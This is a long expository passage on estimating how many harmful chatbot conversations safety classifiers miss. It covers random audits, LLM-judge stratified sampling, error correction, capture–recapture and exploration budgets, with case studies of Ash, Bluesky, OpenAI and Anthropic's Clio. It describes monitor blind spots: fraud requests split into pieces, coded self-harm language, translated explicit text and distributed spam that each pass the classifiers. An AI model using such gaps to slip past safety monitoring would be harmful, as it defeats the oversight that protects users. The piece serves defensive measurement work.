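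Many people calculate an interval by adding and subtracting about two standard errors. Here that would give a recall of 60% to 99%. Both ends are too high because the method assumes symmetric uncertainty, and the uncertainty around four finds is lopsided. Webber (2012) compared several methods in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* and found that intervals from this one often contain the true recall less frequently than they should.

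Webber recommends simulating many plausible values for the number of relevant items in the flagged and unflagged groups, computing recall for each pair, and keeping the middle 95% of the recall values. The simulation draws from a beta-binomial distribution with both prior parameters set to 0.5. In the running example, this gives a recall interval of about 56% to 90%. The method also works when reviewers have labelled only a sample of the flagged conversations.

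The recall estimate can be too high on average when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%.

The range of 54% to 92% is much wider than the textbook margin of error for a sample of 2,000, which is about two percentage points, because the textbook margin applies to the share of the sample that is harmful. Two points is ten times that share if the share is 0.2%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that the true margin on recall is several times larger than such figures imply.

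Reading more conversations narrows the interval slowly. The table assumes that the rate of finds stays at 0.2%.

| Conversations read | Harmful ones found | 95% interval for M | 95% interval for recall | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 540 to 5,060 | 54% to 92% | 67 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 1,130 to 3,220 | 65% to 84% | 267 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 1,410 to 2,700 | 69% to 81% | 667 |

A team that audits 2,000 conversations a week can reach the second row by pooling four weeks, as long as the chatbot and the flaggers didn't change much in that time.

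### When the audit finds nothing

If a share p of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the team reads n random conversations and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

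If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged conversations and find no misses, the miss rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate there would be 1,485 missed conversations, so recall could be as low as 80%.

A team that reports only a point estimate of recall can get a better score by reading fewer conversations. If M is 1,980, a team that reads 2,000 conversations has a 2% chance of finding no misses and reporting perfect recall, while a team that reads 200 has a 67% chance. Webber describes this as a perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own systems. Reporting an interval removes the incentive, because the lower bound on recall after 200 readings with no misses is only 29%.

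Measuring a particular rare harm takes a far larger sample than measuring the total number of misses. A harm that occurs in one unflagged conversation in 10,000 would occur 99 times a week in the example service. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,000 hours. An audit of 2,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of finding one.

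### Sorting the conversations first

An LLM judge can make the same 2,000 readings more informative. Suppose the judge reads all 990,000 unflagged conversations and marks 9,900 as suspicious. Reviewers then read a stratified sample, with some conversations drawn at random from the marked group and the rest from the unmarked group.

| | Marked by the judge | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
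| Conversations that reviewers read | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Harmful ones they found | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Harmful share | 12% | 0.067% | |
| Estimated misses | 1,188 | 653 | 1,841 |

The estimate scales up each sample separately and adds the results:

M = 9,900 × 60/500 + 980,100 × 1/1,500 ≈ 1,841

Recall is then about 77%. The calculation has to treat the two samples separately. Dividing all 61 misses found by all 2,000 conversations read would inflate the miss rate to 3% and M to about 30,000, because suspicious conversations make up a far larger share of the combined sample than of the traffic.

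The 95% interval for M runs from about 1,150 to 4,850, which puts recall between 55% and 84%. Sorting has ruled out the lowest values of M but hardly changed the upper end of the interval, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the one find among the unmarked conversations. Each marked conversation that reviewers read stands for about 20 others, while each unmarked one stands for 653. The estimate would fall to 1,188 if the single find were a reviewer's mistake, and would have risen to nearly 2,500 if reviewers had found a second, so such finds deserve the most careful checking.

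If the team only wants to measure, the best split is proportional to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's harmful share. In this example, that means reading about 225 marked conversations and 1,775 others. Reading 500 marked ones is still reasonable if the team also wants harmful examples for training, since doing so found 61 of them instead of 4.

The judge's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because reviewers label a random sample of both the conversations it marked and those it didn't. A less accurate judge would only make the interval wider. If reviewers read only the marked conversations, they would estimate M at 1,188 and leave out everything the judge missed.

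Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at the company (2026) describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system gives each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its views and its score from a safety classifier, instead of sorting items into two groups. A small constant keeps the chance above zero for items with very low scores. Analysts then correct for the uneven chances with inverse-probability weights. At the same labelling budget, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

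Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that selecting items in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Selecting in proportion to its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because low-scoring items were rarely sampled and the few that were had very large weights. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed centred on the truth but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, while a chatbot team would usually count each conversation once.

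### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a team skipped the human readings and counted the judge's marks directly, its estimate of M in the example would be 9,900, more than five times too high. The judge marks about 65% of the harmful unflagged conversations and 0.88% of the harmless ones, but most of its marks are on harmless conversations because there are so many more of them.

If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the marks. Let θ be the true share of unflagged conversations that are harmful, r the share of harmful ones that the judge marks, and f the share of harmless ones that it marks. The share that it marks overall, p, is

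p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

With p = 1%, r = 64.5% and f = 0.882%, θ is about 0.186%, which gives 1,841 misses again. The two methods agree because r and f came from the stratified sample.

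The result depends heavily on f when harm is rare. The formula would give about 3,100 misses if the team estimated f at 0.8%, about 1,560 at 0.9%, and none at 1%. Dobi and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that 0.1% of views violate. If the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it marks is a mistake. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall acceptable, and applies the correction when the false alarm rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

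A judge that looks accurate on a balanced test set can still greatly overcount violations when they are rare. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* reports a test at TikTok in which roughly half the videos broke the rules on sexually suggestive content. A labelling agent caught 67.5% of the violations and wrongly marked 8.6% of the acceptable videos. If only 1% of videos broke the rules, an agent with those error rates would mark about 9% of all videos as violations.

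Measuring r and f on labelled conversations from the flagged queue is convenient, but it can also bias the estimate of M. Those conversations contain harms that some flagger has already recognised. The judge will probably recognise them too, so r will look too high and the corrected estimate of M will be too low. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers.

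*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen estimator becomes unstable when r is close to f, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. It also describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = (harmful share in the human sample) + λ × (judge's marked share in all traffic − judge's marked share in the human sample)

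Suppose reviewers find 4 harmful conversations in a simple random sample of 2,000, and the judge marks 24 of the 2,000, or 1.2%. The judge marks 1% of all unflagged traffic, so the sample contains slightly too many suspicious conversations. The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, here about 0.12. The corrected rate is 0.2% + 0.12 × (1% − 1.2%), or 0.176%, which gives about 1,740 misses. If the judge's marks were worthless, λ would be close to zero and the team would keep the reviewers' 0.2%.

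No correction works if the judge flags nothing, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five*, a study of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. It had only three categories to choose from, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice", and the gate ignored the judge's scores anyway. The three researchers work for Lumivate and studied a single product. Still, before trusting a count of zero, a team should check that the judge had a suitable category and that somebody has read its notes.

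### The Ash audit

The most detailed published audit of chatbot conversations covers Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash has two safeguards: a classifier that screens the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources, and a chatbot trained to offer such resources.

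An LLM judge read every conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings needed for a judge flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge flags | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
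| Confirmed risk cases | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed at least the 80 confirmed cases. Clinicians in this part of the study saw only conversations that the judge had flagged, so the count excludes any case that both the classifier and the judge missed. The September and December counts aren't directly comparable, because the team raised the judge's threshold after the first batch produced more false alarms than the clinicians could review.

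In 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, the chatbot, Ash, still offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm. In one, the user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning any resources. Stamatis and colleagues report these failures as 3 out of 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 conversations that the judge flagged include 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Among confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3 out of 80, or nearly 4%.

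Clinicians separately read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six contained signs of risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the share of all conversations in which someone at risk got no resources is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The audit gives much weaker evidence about how often Ash fails when someone is at risk, because only about 1% of conversations involved any risk. If Ash failed in 39% of risk cases, a sample of six would still contain no failures about 5% of the time.

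The judge also flagged all six, but the 95% interval for its recall starts at 54%. Stamatis and colleagues use that lower limit to estimate that the 20,000 conversations contain between 3 and about 5.5 failures. This assumes that the judge detects the chatbot's failures as well as it detects other risk cases, which may not be true because language that confuses the chatbot could also confuse the judge. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Ash interpreted the code correctly, but the classifier wasn't triggered when the user later wrote only in code.

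The random sample also gives a rough estimate of the classifier's recall. A rate of 1% implies about 200 risk cases in the 20,000 conversations. If the classifier missed at least 80 of them, it caught at most about 60%. But with only six cases in the random sample, the data are compatible with recall of up to about 80%.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded a fifth researcher's work. They published their judge's full prompt and counted all three unclear cases as failures, but outsiders can't recheck the labels because the transcripts are private.

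### Users who didn't consent

The Ash sample included only users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues note that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. People who are hiding suicidal thoughts might be less willing to share their conversations, or people in distress might be more eager to help with research, so it isn't clear which way the results are biased.

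A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Suppose users who allow auditing account for 60% of the example service's unflagged conversations, or 594,000, and the audit finds that 0.2% of these are harmful. That makes 1,188 misses in this group, but the total also depends on the other 396,000 conversations, which nobody is allowed to read.

| Harm rate among the rest, compared with consenting users | Total misses | Recall |
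|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,584 | 79% |
| The same | 1,980 | 75% |
| Twice | 2,772 | 68% |
| Five times | 5,148 | 54% |

The team can partly check this, because its classifier runs on everyone's conversations. If the classifier flags 1% of conversations in both groups, they are probably similar in the harms it recognises, but they could still differ in the harms it misses. The team should report which users the audit covered and how the estimate changes under assumptions like those in the table.

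### The Bluesky audit

Outsiders can measure recall on Bluesky without permission because posts and moderation labels are public. Singh and colleagues used two samples from 2025 of 1,000 posts each, one of posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled as harmful and one drawn at random from the whole network. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

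They agreed with the moderation service on 837 of the 1,000 labelled posts, a precision of .837. In the random sample, they judged 27 posts harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of .222.

The precision figure describes only the sample. Singh and colleagues drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky applied "porn" to 7.4 million posts and "threat" to fewer than 12,000. They agreed with every "porn" label in the sample but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95%, which estimates the chance that a typical Bluesky label is correct.

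The recall figure needs no such weights, because every post had the same chance of entering the random sample. But the sample contained only 27 harmful posts, of which the service flagged 6, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%. Even so, the result is good evidence that the service misses more than half of what these researchers considered harmful.

Most of the missed posts belonged under labels that moderators apply by hand, usually after someone reports a post. Bluesky had caught none of the 17 harmful posts in this group, but it had caught 6 of the 10 that belonged under labels it applies mostly by machine, such as "porn" and "self-harm". Some of these judgements are debatable, because the researchers read replies without the posts they answered and often noted that they needed more context.

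### Estimating the misses from two flaggers

Capture–recapture takes less work than an audit because it uses only flagged conversations. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and tag some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 10% of the second batch have tags, the tagged fish are probably about 10% of the population.

With two flaggers, the overlap between their catches takes the place of the tags. Suppose the 6,000 confirmed harms in the example service came from two classifiers. Classifier A found 5,000 and classifier B found 4,000, including 3,000 that both found. B caught 60% of what A caught. If B also catches 60% of all harmful conversations, the total is 4,000 / 0.6, or about 6,667. In general, the estimate is

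(harms A found × harms B found) / harms both found

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It puts M at 667, a third of the 1,980 that the random audit suggested.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that the two classifiers catch harms independently. If the audit is right and the total is 7,980, then A missed 2,980 harmful conversations and B caught only 1,000 of those, or 34%. B caught a much larger share of the conversations that A also caught, probably because both respond to openly worded requests. Harms that neither classifier can catch don't appear in the counts at all.

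Karne's tests of overlapping misses used a known number of harmful requests, so they show how large the error can be. Of 344 harmful requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 191 and WildGuard caught 167, including 122 that both caught. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from those counts is about 261 harmful requests in total, which would mean 25 were missed by both classifiers, but the actual number was 108.

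Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count patients from overlapping records. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the most severe cases. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) says that sources in public health often overlap too much for this reason, which makes the estimated total too low.

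The estimate can also be too high if the two flaggers rarely mark the same conversation. This happens when, for example, a classifier catches fraud that users wanted, while users report wrong answers that the classifier can't detect. A third source can help detect such patterns, and the review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, though another classifier with the same blind spot would add little.

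The method becomes valid if one of the two sources is a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls such a source an anchor stream, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes random sampling as a way to guarantee independence by design. The Bluesky audit used a random sample. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 harmful posts in it, which suggests that the network contains 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service finds.

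A team that already reviews all its flags learns more by sampling only unflagged conversations. In the example service, a sample of 2,000 conversations from all traffic would contain about 16 harmful ones, but reviewers would already have labelled 12 of them. Without a random sample, a team can still use the overlap between two classifiers to estimate a rough minimum for the number of misses. If that estimate is in the hundreds, the true number is probably higher.

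### The privacy cost

Reviewers in the simple audit read 1,996 harmless conversations to find four harmful ones. Some of the harmless conversations will concern illness, debt or a marriage, and their users gave the company no reason to look. In the flagged queue, reviewers read fewer than two conversations for each harmful one.

A weekly audit gives each unflagged conversation a 1 in 495 chance of being read. Over a year, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of a person's conversations is about 10% for someone who has one a week and about 65% for someone who has ten. Auditing once a quarter would cut these figures to about 1% and 8%, but reviewers would notice changes later.

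Stratified sampling makes each reading more informative, but reviewers still have to open conversations that look innocent, since those are the only evidence of what the judge misses. The team can reduce the harm to privacy by removing names and account details before anyone reads a transcript, restricting access to a few trained people, and deleting the copies once the labels are final. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and never to act against a user. A chatbot company that makes the same promise would need to decide in advance what to do if a reviewer comes across someone in immediate danger.

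Letting a language model do all the reading protects privacy better. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations and groups the answers into clusters. Researchers see only the counts and cluster descriptions. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

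The protections that make the tool safe also make it a poor substitute for an audit, because they drop any cluster with too few users or conversations. A rare, unfamiliar harm would be in one of those clusters, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 25 times, possibly spread over several clusters. Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", and that its cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues.

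Since nobody reads the underlying conversations, the tool alone can't show how often Claude's answers are wrong. A team could use such a tool for frequent, approximate counts and have people read a small random sample a few times a year to measure its error rates. With harm at 0.2%, that sample would still need to include thousands of conversations.

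## Spending an exploration budget on targeted search

The weekly audit of 2,000 unflagged conversations finds about four harmful ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of M, but a classifier would learn very little from them, especially if each involves a different harm. Collecting 500 examples this way would mean reading 250,000 conversations, which would take more than 8,000 hours.

Targeted search finds more harmful conversations for the same effort. Reviewers read unflagged conversations that there is some reason to suspect, for example because an LLM judge marked them, they resemble an earlier miss, or a colleague has a hunch about them. In the sorted audit described earlier, 12% of the conversations the judge marked were harmful, about sixty times the rate among all unflagged conversations. At that rate, reading 2,000 marked conversations would find about 240 harmful ones. But those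 240 don't represent all traffic, so the team can't estimate M from them alone, and they include only harms that there was already some reason to suspect.

Both kinds of reading use the exploration budget, which is the part of the labelling effort reserved for conversations the current flaggers would not select.

### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner that sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Only tasting shows whether an apple is good. The learner makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one. In a safety pipeline, tasting means reviewing a conversation, and the good apples are the harmful conversations, because those are the ones the team wants to find.

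Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main guarantee. Take a learner that would make at most a mistaken tastings and b mistaken discards if it saw every label. Researchers can convert it into one that sees labels only for the apples it tastes and makes, on average, at most this many mistakes over T apples:

a + 2√(Tb)

The square root comes from balancing wasted tastings against lost good apples. If the learner tastes a random fraction p of the apples it would otherwise discard, it wastes at most pT tastings. It also needs up to b corrections and throws away about 1/p good apples for each, or b/p in total. The sum pT + b/p is smallest when p = √(b/T), where it equals 2√(Tb).

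The example service has about 51 million unflagged conversations a year. Suppose its classifier needs 20 corrections (a guess) to learn every kind of harm it now misses, and that missing a harmful conversation is as bad as ten wasted readings. The sum to minimise is then pT + 10b/p, so the best p is √(10b/T), or about 0.2%. At that rate, reviewers would read about 1,950 unflagged conversations a week. The classifier would miss about 10,000 harmful conversations before it had learned every kind of harm, compared with about 103,000 in a year without exploration.

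This formula is not enough on its own to set a budget, because it assumes that reviewers are always right, that harms don't change, and that some rule the classifier could learn fits every label. The square root is still a useful guide. If misses turn out to do four times as much harm as the team thought, the team should double its exploration. If traffic quadruples, it should read twice as many conversations, which is a smaller share of the total. Raman and colleagues show that when labels are noisy, a similar square-root law holds for the number of mistakes beyond those the best available rule would make.

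The apple-tasting problem also shows why rare harms are hard to learn. If every kind of apple is good except one, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. But if only one kind is good, among an unlimited number, the learner's mistakes keep growing with the number of apples. Looking for one unfamiliar harm in mostly harmless traffic is much closer to the second case, with the harm as the one good kind.

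Nearly all earlier apple-tasting algorithms used randomness to choose which items to check. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can work without randomness, but a team that also wants to measure how much it misses still needs to sample at random.

### What a label costs

Labels are expensive in lending because a bank can only find out whether an applicant it would normally refuse would repay by lending the money. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) gives the bank one point for a repaid loan, minus one for a default and zero for a refusal. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes the same structure in bail decisions, where a court would have to release someone it considered dangerous to get the missing label. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that algorithms in such settings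 must sometimes take actions that look worse in order to gather data, and calls for more work on the ethics of doing so.

Labeling a stored conversation takes only two minutes of a reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy. A chatbot developer therefore has much less excuse than a bank for never exploring, though most of the users who lose privacy did nothing wrong.

Researchers treat lending and bail as bandit problems, named after slot machines, because the decision-maker, like a gambler, learns only about the options they choose. A common strategy, called optimism, scores each option at the upper end of its plausible value and picks the highest. If the result is worse than expected, the new data lower that option's score. The strategy explores automatically, so it seems like a good way to run a review queue.

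*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows how targeted search can fail. In its example, a platform has text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The algorithm has information about the text posts but no labels for videos. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long, so a mistake about one matters more, and a backlog of them is already waiting for review when the first videos arrive. Even the most optimistic estimate of the value of reviewing a video is too low to put it ahead of the text posts. Reviewers almost certainly never see a video, and the algorithm leaves them all up because it has no evidence against them.

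The algorithm selects posts for review based only on the benefit to each post, without counting how the label would improve its classification of later posts. Lykouris and Weng fix this with a separate queue for types of post that the algorithm can't yet classify confidently. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. This uses little of their time because the number of posts sent to the queue grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

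A safety team can copy this by reserving some reviewing time for exploration, so that urgent flags don't take all of it. But the algorithm starts with a list of types, so it can detect that videos have no labels. A new harm hidden among ordinary requests for writing help has no type of its own, so the same check would miss it.

Instead of exploring, a team can account for the missing labels during training. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can put a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, after a single round and even if the population never changes. To address this, they assume a range for each unlabelled case's chance of a positive label and train against roughly the worst value in that range. In lending experiments, this method nearly matched a model trained on every label.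 But its guarantee weakens as the share of unlabelled cases grows and the ranges widen. In the example service, 99% of conversations have no label, so the ranges would have to be very narrow, and the team would need exploration to narrow them.

### Tax audits that do two jobs

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two goals as a safety team. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, and it audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both.

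The researchers used the IRS's random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. The IRS had examined every return in that sample, so the researchers knew the correct result for each one. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and got the results a year later.

The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predicted recovery. Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows.

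1. A model predicts how much money each audit would recover.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It picks a bin at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
4. After the audits, it estimates the average for all taxpayers using inverse-probability weights.

One setting controls how strongly the method favours the high bins. The table gives two versions with different settings, and its error columns refer to the estimate for all taxpayers.

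| Method | Money recovered | Average error (bias) | Spread of the error | Audits that recovered under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Optimistic | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 39% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
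| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher yield | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Every targeted method recovered more than three times as much as random audits, and the differences among the targeted methods are within the uncertainty. The methods differ much more in their estimates. Greedy selection's estimates were off by 16% on average, with a small spread, so they would look reliable from year to year while being wrong. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of the bias, but any single estimate could easily be off by a quarter.

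An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 15% for random audits, and 10% for the greedy-plus-random method with a model's estimate. Henderson and colleagues still consider an estimate unacceptable for many public purposes if it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. A safety team should be wary of such estimates too, because the researchers could measure the bias only by comparing the estimates with the true values, which a safety team doesn't have.

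Greedy selection may also have done unusually well here because its predictions were imprecise and taxpayers varied a lot, so it audited many returns that a random sample would also have included. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population. A classifier that confidently gives a whole kind of harm a low score would explore even less.

The optimistic method audited more people with high incomes, whose tax returns were hardest to predict, without recovering more money. A safety search that prioritizes uncertain cases could similarly select many conversations that are ambiguous under the policy, where another label would resolve little of the uncertainty.

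Audits that find nothing burden people who paid what they owed. Just over half of the random tax audits recovered less than $200. In the example service, reading a random conversation finds nothing 99.8% of the time. When harm is this rare, strongly favouring suspicious conversations is also riskier, because it can produce very large weights like those in Pinterest's simulation.

### OpenAI's moderation pipeline in 2022

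The most detailed published account of an exploration budget in an AI company is *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained the classifier behind its moderation service. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal details and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. They then selected texts for labelling through three streams.

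- The random stream kept part of the data similar to ordinary traffic.
- The high-score stream drew at random from texts that scored above a threshold for some category.
- The uncertainty stream took texts with scores closest to 0.5.

OpenAI pooled the streams and used metadata to adjust the mix, weighting groups by the square root of their size. If one group had 10,000 texts and another had 100, the smaller group's share would rise from 1% to 9%. This can help find a missed harm concentrated in a small group.

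To test the approach, Markov and colleagues trained two classifiers from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifiers scored 500,000 production texts and received about 2,000 new labels apiece. One received labels for randomly chosen texts and the other for texts selected from the combined streams. About 40% of the selected texts were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm texts made up 1.85% of the selected texts and 0.09% of the random ones. At those rates, 6,000 labels would include about 110 self-harm texts from selection and about five from random sampling. The classifier trained on selected texts improved more in every category.

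OpenAI also created synthetic examples. When it had no data for a category, it prompted GPT-3 with templates that varied details such as the narrator, the writing level and a word to include. For rare categories, it later added real examples to the prompts and had people label the results, which gave a noticeable improvement. Another set of templates paired insults about groups of people with the same insults about objects, to teach the classifier that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself.

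The table compares the gains from these templates with those from labelled production data. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarise precision across levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
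| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |

Synthetic data helped with hate, which the templates targeted, but production data helped far more in all four categories. Some of that gain probably came from the classifier learning what OpenAI's traffic looks like, since production texts were much longer than the public examples and the test also used production texts. Adding a set of unchecked synthetic examples twice the size of the existing labelled dataset made the classifier worse.

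### Harms that score as safe

OpenAI's high-score and uncertainty streams both depend on the classifier the team wants to improve. Suppose 500 of the week's missed conversations in the example service are fraud requests split into pieces, and the classifier scores each one 0.02. That score is too low for the high-score stream and too far from 0.5 for the uncertainty stream, so neither stream selects them.

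The random stream can find them, though slowly. A sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain one of the 500 on average, with a 64% chance of containing at least one. One example isn't enough to train on, but a targeted search can start from it. The 40% yield in OpenAI's experiment therefore shows only that selection finds more of the harms a classifier can partly recognise.

A team can make the search depend less on the classifier by choosing conversations for their variety. Markov and colleagues didn't try this, citing limits on computing power. Suppose the example service groups its 990,000 unflagged conversations into 400 clusters by topic, and reviewers read five random conversations from each. If the 500 frauds make up half of one cluster of 1,000 conversations, the five readings from that cluster have a 97% chance of including at least one fraud. If the frauds are spread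 evenly across topics, clustering hardly improves on the 64% chance from a simple random sample of the same size. The team knows each conversation's chance of selection, so it can use these labels with inverse-probability weights.

### Clio and its successor

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the clustering tool now called Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic built partly to look for risks nobody had anticipated. An analyst can browse a map of the clusters without knowing in advance what to look for. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so processing all of the example service's unflagged conversations would have cost about $480 a week.

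To find weaknesses in its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, Anthropic then compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. In clusters with high ratings but few flags, the classifiers may have missed concerning conversations.

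The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in another about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The comparison also revealed false alarms, including on advice about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

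These percentages don't estimate recall, because Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed would have looked like a safe cluster.

Clio also found a coordinated spam operation in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic removed the accounts. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so a reviewer who saw one in a random sample would correctly have labelled it harmless, and an audit of single conversations would not have counted the abuse.

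Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so a single case of extreme misuse can disappear into a large cluster about something else. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and that people should check its results before acting on them. For safety work, Anthropic turned off the minimum cluster sizes that protect privacy in its research and allowed a few authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts. This makes small patterns easier to see but gives users less privacy.

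According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company's own teams use the tool to study usage. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used it to analyse about 250,000 conversations. The groups studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, not safety failures, but some clusters revealed violations of Anthropic's policies. The company passes such results to its Safeguards team in aggregate form. It is unclear from the post whether Anthropic still compares concern ratings with flag rates.

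In its appendix, Anthropic advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and notes that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and then with a threatening letter, the letter may never appear in a cluster title. A safety team can still use clusters to choose what to read next.

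### Following a lead

Once somebody has found an unfamiliar harm, reviewers can search for more cases of it. For example, if the random audit finds a fraud that a user requested piece by piece, reviewers can search for others like it.

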